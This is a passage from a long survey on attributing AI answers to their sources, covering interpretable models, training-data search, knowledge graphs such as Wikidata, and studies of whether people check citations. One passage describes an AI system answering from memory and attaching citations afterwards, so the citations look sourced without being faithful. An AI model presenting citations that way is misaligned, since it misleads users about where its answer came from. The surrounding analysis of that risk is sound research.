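In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that was designed from the start to be traceable. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace "any token it generates" to the user's input, to concepts that people understand, and to its training data. It is a diffusion language model, so it fills in blocks of blank positions, several tokens at a time, instead of always writing the next token.

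Before training, the company used a program to label about 11 billion chunks of text with concepts from a list of some 33,000. One is "academic and commercial publishing". Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the model uses them. At each position, a language model's last layer produces a list of numbers, *h*, which a final step turns into a score for every possible token. Steerling splits this list into three parts:

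*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is the contribution of the labelled concepts. Each concept has its own fixed list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is at that position. The second part, *u*, works the same way for about 100,000 concepts that the model finds for itself and nobody has labelled. The remainder, *ε*, is whatever the concepts leave out. The final step only multiplies and adds, so the score of a token *y* splits in the same way:

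score of *y* = *k*·*W*_y + *u*·*W*_y + *ε*·*W*_y

where *W*_y is the list of numbers that the final step uses for *y*. A developer can read off how much each concept added to the score of, say, "1962".

Madsen and colleagues stress that this split is exact. But they define *ε* as whatever is left over, so the parts would add up for any choice of concepts, including meaningless ones. The split is informative only if the remainder is small and the labels are right, and training pushes the model towards both. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to token scores, although this figure includes unlabelled concepts.

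Soon after the launch, an outside critic objected that training a model's internal concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts have little effect on its decisions. Madsen and colleagues discuss a related problem called leakage, in which a concept labelled "sports", for example, might also carry hidden information about gender.

One way to test the objection is to turn a concept up inside the model and see whether the text changes. Madsen and colleagues tried this on 72 concepts near the end of the main training run. The concepts appeared more strongly in the text, but the text became less fluent, and roughly a third of the concepts did not activate at any setting. Describing the concept in the prompt balanced content and fluency better, scoring 1.156 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 1.020 for turning it up internally. The researchers then added phases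 that trained the model to respond to such changes, which raised the score from 1.088 to 1.189 in a trial run. The concepts therefore have some causal effect on the output, though the model needed extra training to respond well.

The concept layer's effect on capability is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, but those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which also affects the scores. In a cleaner comparison, using pairs of small models with and without the layer, Madsen and colleagues found that the layer slightly changed how quickly the models improved with more computing power, and they saw no loss in performance that grew with size. But a version without the remainder, in which every prediction had to pass through the concepts, performed so much worse that the researchers kept the remainder.

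### Searching for similar meaning

A list of active concepts doesn't name any documents. To connect an answer to its training data, Steerling-8B relies on a separate search:

1. The system cuts the answer into chunks, runs each one through the model again, and averages the model's internal numbers into a single list.
2. A small network converts this list into the format of a different model, which has already produced a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 11 billion training chunks.
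3. The system returns the training chunks whose lists are most similar.

Compression shrinks the index to 808 gigabytes, far less than the 52 terabytes that Barmina and colleagues needed for exact matching on a larger collection. Madsen and colleagues tested the compressed index by searching for 1,000 of its chunks, and 96.8% of them appeared among their own top ten results. This shows that compression does little harm to the search, but not that the results are related to how the model arrived at an answer.

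The company's claims about this search have changed. In March, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) described it as tracing an output back to "the specific training documents that shaped it". The examples in the post don't support this description. For the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", the search returned a page about Abraham Lincoln. For the opening of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, it returned a passage about disproof by counterexample and a snippet from a blog post about changing culture through language. In August, Madsen and colleagues called the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

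The search needs evidence even as a proxy, because the rankings from text-meaning and gradient methods agreed so little in Schoenegger and Roth's comparison. In their own paper, Madsen and colleagues call such a search meaningful if its scores reflect how the model itself represents the text. Steerling's search falls short of this standard because its index uses another model's representation and a learned conversion between the two.

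Similarity of meaning is not one of the four relations that "source" can stand for. The Lincoln page does not match or support the Obama sentence, and may not have influenced it. But the search can find a reworded passage that OLMoTrace would miss, and someone who reads that passage may find that it supports the claim.

### Training a model to name its documents

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues gave each training document a unique identifier and trained a model on the text and identifier together, so that it would associate the two. They then trained it on examples in which an answer comes with the identifier of a document that supports it. The resulting model could answer a question from its parameters and cite a training document without any search.

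The experiments used a small collection of synthetic text. The model learned to cite the right documents with little loss in its ability to predict text, but this depended on adding altered copies of the documents to the training data. Otherwise, a model can learn to produce a document's identifier after the full text without connecting that identifier to the individual facts in the document.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real documents in *Cite Pretrain*. They continued the training of two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, along with new documents. Their method, active indexing, generates extra training text that restates each fact in several ways and trains the model to link documents to facts and facts to documents. This improved citation precision by up to 30.2% compared with attaching an identifier to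 each document. The method requires more training, and results were still improving when the added text reached 16 times the length of the original. Adding that much text to a collection of trillions of tokens would take a great deal of computation.

These models are trained to name a document that contains the answer, so the training targets support. When only one document states a fact, the model must have learned the fact from that document, so support and influence coincide. When thousands of pages repeat a fact, the model learns to name one of them, and its choice is little evidence of which pages influenced the answer. The identifier is also generated text, so it needs the same checks as a web address written by a chatbot.

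### Keeping knowledge in separate parts

Another approach keeps some of the data out of the model's shared parameters. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) did this in *SILO Language Models* to reduce legal risk. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and put riskier material, such as copyrighted books and news, in a store that the model searches as it writes.

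In one version, each entry in the store records a context and the token that came next. At every step, the system finds the entries whose contexts most resemble the current one and gives each a weight *wᵢ*, with closer matches weighing more and all the weights adding up to 1. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

*P*(*y*) = *λ* × (sum of *wᵢ* over entries followed by *y*) + (1 − *λ*) × *P*_model(*y*)

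where *λ* sets how much the store counts. Suppose that the text so far is "The Space Needle was built for the", *λ* is 0.4, and the parameters alone give "1962" a probability of 0.2. The search finds three entries:

| Entry | Weight | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1962 |
| B | 0.3 | 1962 |
| C | 0.1 | 1964 |

The probability of "1962" is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, and entry A supplies 0.24 of it. No other method in this section gives an exact figure for how much a stored document contributed to an answer. But if a developer deletes entry A and no new entry takes its place, the weights of B and C grow to 0.75 and 0.25, and the probability becomes 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.12 = 0.42. That is a drop of only 0.06. As with influence in training, repetition makes it hard to see how important any single document is. Here, though, a developer can delete a whole group of documents and run the model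 again to measure the effect, which takes seconds instead of a new training run.

SILO's model did poorly by itself on kinds of text that its open training data lacked. With the store, it closed 90% of the gap to a model trained on a broader collection that included such text. But it needs storage for the entries and time to search them at every token. Only the contributions of entries in the store can be measured exactly. The part of the prediction that comes from the parameters is as hard to trace as in any other model. An entry can also raise the probability of "1962" because its wording is similar, even if it is about a different building, so an entry that contributes a lot may not support the answer.

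*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole datasets in separate parts of a model. Each data owner starts from the same public model, trains an additional module, called an expert, on private data, and shares only that module. In the combined model, a component called a router sets how much each expert contributes to each token. The operator can leave out any expert without retraining, for instance when its owner withdraws permission. On 31 tasks, adding the experts improved results by an average of 41% over the public model alone. The largest version had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion for each token.

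FlexOlmo lets an operator test whether a whole dataset affected an answer. For a publisher's archive, the operator can run the model with and without the expert trained on that archive. But the test can't single out an individual article, and the answer may stay the same because the public data also contain the fact.

### Models with little to recall

Models that cite retrieved pages may still answer from memory. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to remove that memory. Before training, a program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each placeholder refers to the same entity only within one document, so the model can learn how sentences about people work without learning facts about anyone in particular. When someone asks a question, the program replaces the names in the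 question and the retrieved text, then restores them in the answer.

The researchers trained matching pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on ordinary text and the other on text with placeholders. The table gives results for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens. LAMA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA are sets of factual questions.

| Test | Ordinary model | Placeholder model |
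|---|---|---|
| LAMA, correct without any documents | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Natural Questions, score with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, score with retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions, declined to answer | 11% | 19% |
| Natural Questions, unsupported answers when the model could choose to search | 21.5% | 13.2% |

The placeholder model also searched more often, on 56% of the Natural Questions instead of 41%. If these results carry over to large models, they would narrow the gap between citation correctness and citation faithfulness. A model that can't recall Germany's capital has to take "Berlin" from the page, so the page it cites is more likely to be the one it used. But the influence on its answer comes from the retrieved text, not from the training data.

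The collapse in recall is weak evidence that the facts are missing from the model's parameters. The question "Where was PERSON1 born?" doesn't identify the person, so the model would fail whatever its parameters contained. Some facts probably do remain in them, because the program missed an estimated 10% to 13% of names and was designed to leave dates and numbers in place. Placeholders may also make reading easier, because the model can answer with one reserved token where an ordinary model has to spell out a name. Cohen and colleagues report that the trends held when they varied how they used placeholders at the question stage, which suggests that this advantage isn't the whole explanation.

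The drawback is that the model is nearly useless for factual questions unless it has documents to read, and a program must first replace the names in every question and passage. The largest models tested had 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each one further on every benchmark before testing it. Much of a large model's usefulness comes from its knowledge of the world, including knowledge of which search to run and which page to distrust. These experiments were too small to show how much of that knowledge would be lost by replacing the names.

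## Can claims be kept in a graph that leads back to their evidence?

A knowledge graph is a database of separate claims, each stored as a subject, a relation and an object, and each claim can carry references. A language model doesn't store its knowledge as separate claims, which is one reason its answers are hard to trace. An AI system that took a claim from a knowledge graph could pass the references on to its user. Volunteers and scientists have maintained such graphs for years, so there is some evidence about how well the references work.

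### A statement and its references

Wikidata is a knowledge graph that volunteers and their programs have edited since 2012. By 2024 it had over 113 million items, according to Schuster, Anjomshoaa and Polleres in *Assessing the Reliability and Scientific Rigor of References in Wikidata*. Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, explain its structure using the entry for the painter Diego Velázquez:

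| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Diego Velázquez (item Q297) |
| Relation | date of birth (property P569) |
| Object | 1599 |
| Reference | Spanish Biographical Dictionary |

The reference is a separate entry in the graph, and it also supports the painter's date of death. If the dictionary turned out to be unreliable, a program could follow the links and list both dates for checking.

Wikidata accepts contradictory statements as long as each has a reference. Its editors therefore argue less about whether a claim is true than about whether its source is relevant and reliable. A system that copies a statement from Wikidata may be copying one that no one has judged to be true.

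A Wikidata reference names a source but doesn't describe how that source came about. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), can record that history. It describes entities (things such as documents and charts), activities (the processes that make or change them) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. Using the record, she can trace the chart back to figures grouped by region, and those figures back to a government dataset. She can also see that Derek, of Chart Generators Inc, grouped the figures and drew the chart, so she knows whom to ask about it. To find where the error entered, she can compare the dataset with the grouped figures.

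A PROV record is only someone's account of what happened. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for the standard, two people's conflicting accounts of the same thing can both be valid PROV.

Some scientists publish single claims in a package called a nanopublication. Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues (2018), in *Nanopublications*, show one with three parts:

- The assertion is that a hairy woodpecker ate a bark beetle in a conifer wood in 1962.
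- The provenance is a study reported in a 1985 paper.
- The publication information says that a software tool created the package from a dataset attributed to Allen Hurlbert in 2017.

By 2018 there were 10.8 million nanopublications, mostly in the life sciences. On average, each contained 5.7 statements about the claim and 11.3 about its provenance. A nanopublication's identifier includes a code computed from its entire content, so anyone can detect a later change, but a false claim can have a valid code too. Some of the claims come from programs that extract links between genes and diseases from millions of abstracts. A program that misreads an abstract will attach a real paper to a claim the paper doesn't make.

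### How good Wikidata's references are

Estimates of the share of Wikidata statements with at least one reference range from about two thirds to three quarters. Amaral and colleagues found 77% in a random sample of a fifth of the graph. *RQSS*, by Hosseini Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill, gives a 2022 count of over 73%, and *Reference Statistics in Wikidata Topical Subsets* gives about 68%. The counts differ in date and probably in method, so they don't establish a trend. The figure shouldn't reach 100%, because Wikidata's rules don't require references for common knowledge, such as that the sun is a star. In mid-2026, staff were still building a monthly measure of how often statements that need a reference have one, according to *Reference Completeness of Wikidata's Data*, an entry in the project's task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator.

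Amaral and colleagues checked the quality of 2,310 references in six languages, using crowd workers and, where possible, programs. They counted a reference as relevant if it supported the statement, and as authoritative if its publisher met Wikipedia's standard for reliable sources. About 92% were relevant and 67% were authoritative. The authoritative share was 95% for Dutch references and 91% for English ones, but only 52% for Japanese ones, many of which pointed to Wikipedia. Each language had equal weight in the sample, so the averages don't describe Wikidata as a whole, where most references are in English.

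The references that were easiest to check were often the least authoritative. Links to Wikipedia articles were easy to read and supported their statements 98% of the time, but Wikipedia is a secondary source that anyone can edit. Links to other websites supported their statements 90% of the time. References that named a source, such as a database, without linking to a page did so 26% of the time, partly because the workers couldn't find or open the relevant passage. In a separate sample of web links, about 68% led to files in JSON, a data format meant for programs. AI systems can read these easily, but the argument for provenance depends on people being able to check sources too.

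Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues scored references on 34 measures that a program can compute, and the average score was 0.58 out of 1. The references scored well on accuracy, availability and security, and worse on completeness and verifiability. The average combines these different qualities, so it doesn't mean that 58% of references are good.

Statements can also be wrong or out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an audit of 557 questions drawn from Wikidata's entries on obscure subjects. One entry credited Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it. Another still listed Roku's headquarters as Los Gatos, though the company had moved to San Jose in 2019.

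### Forethought's proposal

Wikidata holds only what its editors have entered. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a system that would trace claims wherever people meet them, whether in news articles, research papers, social media posts or AI answers. It has five components:

1. **Splitting.** A program breaks each document into atomic claims. It tags each one with its context, whether it is new or repeats an earlier source, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.
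2. **Tracking.** The program follows the citations for each claim, then the citations in those sources, and so on, to build a tree. Where an author gives no citation, it estimates which earlier source the claim probably came from.
3. **Trust propagation.** An algorithm works out how reliable a claim is from the quality of the sources at each level of the tree. It adjusts for conflicts of interest, for sources that cite each other in a circle, and for groups that cite each other to look more credible.
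4. **Repository.** A public database stores assessments of commonly cited sources and keeps their earlier versions. People can endorse or object to individual links.
5. **Interface.** A reader who taps a claim sees a short summary of why it seems reliable or contested, and can open the whole tree. Other software can use the same data.

With these components, Betty could have tapped the newspaper's claim about crime and followed it to the government dataset without needing to find a PROV record.

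AI answers are easy to add to the graph if the system retrieves documents and can report which ones it used. Otherwise, tracing them may require help from the company that runs the model. Forethought suggests placing little trust in AI answers that come without sources, which would give developers a reason to build systems whose answers people can audit.

This incentive rewards answers that have sources, even if the answers didn't come from those sources. A developer could easily satisfy it by letting the model answer from memory and adding citations afterwards. Those citations might be correct, but they would not be faithful, because the model didn't use the cited sources to produce its answer.

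Forethought expects the largest benefit to come from people changing what they choose to say. It compares honesty to corruption. Where lying is common, liars face few consequences and keep lying, but where most public statements are honest, others notice and investigate suspicious ones, so people are usually better off being honest. A society could settle into either state, and cheap tools for checking claims might push it towards honesty. Forethought argues that an honest society would also make it harder to gain power by manipulation and easier to see which actions risk a catastrophe. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if people who are caught lying lose something. Exposure won't deter a politician whose supporters don't care whether a statement is true.

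Forethought sees no technical barrier to building the system, but lists several obstacles:

- Language models make mistakes, and these accumulate when one model's output becomes another's input, as they do in research agents.
- Checking everything would cost too much. For a related tool that would flag misleading rhetoric as people read, Forethought estimates 3 million tokens per hour of reading, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars at 2025 prices. A shared repository would help by spreading the cost of each assessment over many readers.
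- The system seems most useful once it is large, so early users would get little from it and its builders would get little feedback.
- Whether one document cites another is mostly an objective question, but how far to trust the cited document is partly subjective.
- Most people won't look for such a tool. Forethought suggests building it into platforms they already use, or offering it first to experts whose work reaches everyone else, as weather satellites do through forecasts.

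Readers have asked who would control the judgements. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased. The person who replied agreed that this mattered, said it might hold back some of the tools, and suggested testing how fair and well calibrated AI systems are. Under a related post, another reader argued that what matters most is who runs the systems that filter and rank claims. A single trust score would give its operator a lot of influence. Storing the evidence and objections separately from the score would limit this, because other groups could compute different scores from the same graph.

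### When three reports count as one

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, which means odds of 1 to 1. Three websites then report it. Each report is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the websites worked independently, the reader can multiply:

odds after the reports = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, or 27 to 1

That is a probability of about 96%. But if two of the websites copied the third, they would have repeated its report whether or not it was true, so their reports add no evidence and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. The same three links in a graph can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the websites got their information.

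In practice, the reader may not know whether anyone copied. Suppose that an independent website reports the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives the ratio of three. Let *c* be the probability, judged before seeing the reports, that two of the websites copy whatever the third says. Then:

odds after the reports = [(1 − *c*) × 0.6³ + *c* × 0.6] / [(1 − *c*) × 0.2³ + *c* × 0.2]

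| Chance of copying (*c*) | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| 1% | 22 to 1 | 96% |
| 10% | 9.4 to 1 | 90% |
| 50% | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| 100% | 3 to 1 | 75% |

A 10% chance that three websites copy each other cuts the odds that a claim they all report is true by about two thirds. If each website has a 20% chance of reporting a given falsehood, three independent websites would all report it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), whereas websites that copy each other would do so 20% of the time. When all three report a false claim, copying is therefore the more likely explanation, even if it seemed improbable at first.

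A program can easily do the multiplication, so the quality of a trust score depends mainly on detecting copies. A program can also follow a citation or find identical wording, but many websites reword a story without naming their source. Two newspapers may also have relied on the same press release, with no link between them. Shared mistakes are a better clue to copying than shared truths, because accurate sources agree anyway, while independent sources seldom make the same odd mistake. But this clue helps only if someone already knows the statement is wrong. *Design Sketches* relies on the trust algorithm to detect circular citations but doesn't explain how it would do so.

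A program that traces Wikidata statements to their sources could count a statement as evidence for itself, because Wikidata supplies the data for summary boxes in Wikipedia articles and some Wikidata statements cite Wikipedia. *SQuIREL* (2026), a measure of how richly Wikidata describes a subject, partly avoids this by ignoring references that record an import from another Wikimedia project. But it rewards entries for having many different references, and it counts two websites as different even if one copied the other. People can also create such copies on purpose to make a false claim look well supported.

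### Quoted, compressed and inferred claims

Trust also depends on how a claim relates to its source. Suppose a page says: "The Space Needle opened on 21 April 1962, the first day of the fair." An answer could use this sentence in three ways:

| Link | Claim in the answer | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The Space Needle opened on 21 April 1962. | Whether the words are the same |
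| Compression | The tower opened with the fair. | Whether the shorter version keeps the meaning |
| Inference | Visitors could go up the tower on every day of the fair. | Whether the conclusion follows |

The inference might be wrong even if the page is right, because the tower could have closed for a day. An ordinary citation looks the same in all three rows. A graph could label each link so readers would know which claims need the most care.

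In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can add such labels. They collected about 5,200 English and Chinese sentences, mostly from summaries and answers to questions. GPT-4o proposed the source sentences and the type of each link, and graduate students corrected its work. Eleven models then had to find the source sentences and label the links. The labels included a fourth type for rare cases such as contradiction.

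The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 51 out of 100 on an average of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. It scored under 10 without a search program to narrow down the candidate sentences first. With the search, it scored 65 for finding the source sentences and 39 for finding them and also labelling the link correctly. GPT-4o, with the same search, labelled only 299 of 672 inferences correctly and called 311 of them compressions, so a graph built this way would often present a conclusion as a summary.

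People also find the boundary between the types unclear. The students' agreement on the type of link was between 0.49 and 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the models' errors are therefore matters of opinion. The texts contained no invented claims, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise that a sentence has no source.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, *GenProve*, to label its links to sources as it writes. It is based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After each sentence, it gives the source document, the relevant sentence in that document and the type of link. The researchers first trained it on 12,540 examples with checked labels. They then had it write several answers to each question in a further set, and rewarded answers that resembled the reference answer and had the right links.

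The table gives F1 scores for each type of link. A link counts as correct only if its document, sentence and type are all correct.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65 | 26 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 49 | 8 | 11 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 15 | 4 |

Every model in the table did best on quotations. Inference was the hardest type for Gemini and GPT-5, but GenProve did slightly worse on compression than on inference. A model that cites the right sentence but calls an inference a compression gets no credit, so the low scores don't mean that the large models reason badly. GenProve also had thousands of examples of how this dataset uses the labels, while the other models had only instructions. The labels can also be loose. In the paper's illustration, a sentence about Henry VIII's marriage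 counts as a quotation although it rewords its source.

Naming the right document was much easier. GenProve's F1 rose from 51 to 92 when Wei and colleagues scored only the document and ignored the sentence and the type. They also found that training with the reward for links alone raised the F1 for links from 51 to 60 but made the answers worse.

Even with a perfect label, the reader would still have to check whether the source supports the claim. This is easy for a quotation but harder for an inference, because the reasoning may depend on facts that the source never mentions and may require expertise that the reader lacks. A graph could help by storing the missing steps as separate claims with their own sources, but someone would still have to check that the conclusion follows from them.

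Simple automatic checks can't take over this work. *Beyond fabrication* reports a test of a program that accepted a claim if its number appeared in the source. It accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that had the wrong source or none, since the same number can describe a different result. A stricter program also compared the number's context. On new data, 27 of the 29 claims it certified were traceable, but it failed to certify many other good ones.

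### What is lost when prose becomes statements

Short statements are easy to search and combine, but they leave things out. In GraphRAG's answer about electric cars in China, described earlier, a model turned a possible cause into a definite one when it rewrote the text. Splitting a document into subject, relation and object can cause the same error, because the format has no natural place for "may". It can also remove the context that identifies the subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the question "In what year was Putnam founded?", which nobody can answer without knowing which Putnam it means. Short statements can also hide disputes. The audit found that Wikidata had recorded one answer to a politically contested question about a cape in Crimea.

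Wikidata's remedy is the qualifier, an extra field attached to a statement. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) gives the example of per capita income in Albany, New Zealand. The bare statement gives only the amount, 31,800 New Zealand dollars, and qualifiers add the year, 2018, and the source, that year's census. Other qualifiers can record how someone measured a value or what caused an event. But someone has to fill in each qualifier, and a program that reads only the subject, relation and object will miss them all.

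Some claims cannot be put into the format. *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) calls it "unrealistic in many cases" to require a formal version of a scientific result, and proposes letting authors attach an English sentence instead. The sentence preserves hedges and complicated conditions, but makes it harder for a program to detect when two nanopublications contain the same claim, so the paper also tests ways of grouping similar sentences.

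Keeping the original passage next to each statement lets a reader see what the statement left out. *Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) describes a similar system for database records, which stores every original record in the graph and links each extracted entity to the records it came from, so that an answer can cite them. The system measures the share of entities that have such a link. But a linked record may not support the graph's claims about the entity, so a high share isn't evidence of accuracy.

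### Whether graphs make answers more accurate

A graph could make an AI system's answers more accurate when they combine facts from several documents. For example, to find out which companies in a city have changed owners, a system can follow links from the city to its companies and from each company to its owners, whereas a text search might miss a document that doesn't mention the city. A graph built by a language model can also make answers worse, because any fact the model misreads or overlooks will be wrong or missing in every later answer that depends on it.

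The available results don't show which effect is larger. GraphRAG answers questions from a graph, and many of its claims in the VeriTrail tests lacked full support. A graph therefore doesn't prevent unsupported claims, but the tests didn't compare GraphRAG with a system that searched the same news articles directly. A fair comparison would give both systems the same documents, questions and language model. It would also score simple and multi-step questions separately, since a graph adds little when one passage contains the whole answer.

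## Do citations help people catch false answers?

The argument for tracking sources is that people can judge whether a source supports a claim even when they can't judge whether the claim is true. This only works if people look at the source, and they rarely do.

### How often people open cited pages

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear on many search pages with links to their sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. These adults clicked a cited link in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources.

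The 1% is approximate. The researchers repeated the searches in April to find out which sources the summaries cited, and recorded only the first three links in each summary, so they may have missed some clicks. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it as a click on the summary.

People also clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary was present, in 8% of visits compared with 15%. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the difference remained after they accounted for query type and differences between people. The data are observational, so they can't establish that the summaries caused the difference.

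Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether the overviews reduce clicks to outside websites. They recruited 1,065 US adults to use a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites when the extension hid it and 0.38 when they could see it. They clicked on no outside websites in 54% of these searches without the overview and 72% with it. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved similarly.

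In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) puts their share at 7% of outbound clicks on searches with an overview. At 0.38 clicks per search, either share comes to about three clicks on a cited link per 100 searches. This is more than Pew found, but the two studies used different samples and counted clicks differently.

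Google has since begun giving website owners click data for its AI features. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some of the first click-through rates owners shared were lower than those for ordinary search and others were higher. These rates don't show whether visitors came to check an answer or to read more.

Many searches are too trivial to need checking, so a low click rate doesn't prove that people accept false answers. But people may not check much even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked them about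 12%. They rated most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

### Citations and trust

Citations might make answers look more reliable even if people rarely open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got citations to random pages that the system had found for other people's questions.

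Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. The effect is small, less than a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation. The analysis treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Ding and colleagues' results don't establish that random citations increase trust, although they say so in their abstract. In their main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. This implies that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points, but they did not test that gain for significance. Their only direct comparison with uncited answers used random citations that people had checked. Trust in those answers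 averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them. Even that is a high estimate, because a check only meant moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them.

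### Which citations people prefer

Developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, so a preference for citations can affect how models write. *Search Arena* (2025) collected such choices for models that search the web and found that users favoured answers with more citations. One extra unit on the study's citation scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55% (a coefficient of 0.209). According to *SciArena* (2025), Search Arena's users favoured more citations even when the citations didn't support the claims.

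*SciArena*, however, found that researchers comparing answers to scientific questions preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations and cared less about how many there were. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for the length and content of the answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while the same increase in the diversity of its sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win. The judges were experts and could open the sources, and either fact might explain why long lists of citations impressed them less.

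How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to how often it is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found no significant correlation between the two. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

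### Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

Trust ratings don't measure whether people catch errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in an experiment with 308 people, using an analysis registered in advance. Each person answered eight hard questions that had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI model called Theta helped them, but it was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

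The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, whereas explanations made them more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. But even with the format that worked best, about two thirds of people followed the AI when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so people might catch more errors on subjects they know.

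Most chatbots explain their answers, so the practical question is what links add to an explanation. Here they raised the share of people who rejected a wrong answer from 17.2% to 23.1%. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability *q*, then:

share of correct final answers = *q* × (share correct when the AI is right) + (1 − *q*) × (share correct when it is wrong)

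For an AI that is right 90% of the time, this calculation gives 72.1% with an explanation alone, 69.2% with links alone and 74.2% with both. People catch the most errors with links alone, but they also reject more right answers. When the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, an explanation with links gives better overall results than links alone. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI as they treated Theta, but the experiment did not test this.

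Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. The links probably helped, but people who chose to open them may also have been more careful to begin with.

Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although only 31.8% of those answers were correct. Nakano and colleagues warned of this risk when they built WebGPT.

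The experiment also tested citations under favourable conditions. All the links led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information, so a person who opened one could often find that it contradicted Theta's wrong answer. Chatbots sometimes cite dead links or pages that don't address the claim, which would help readers much less.

### Debate with verified quotes

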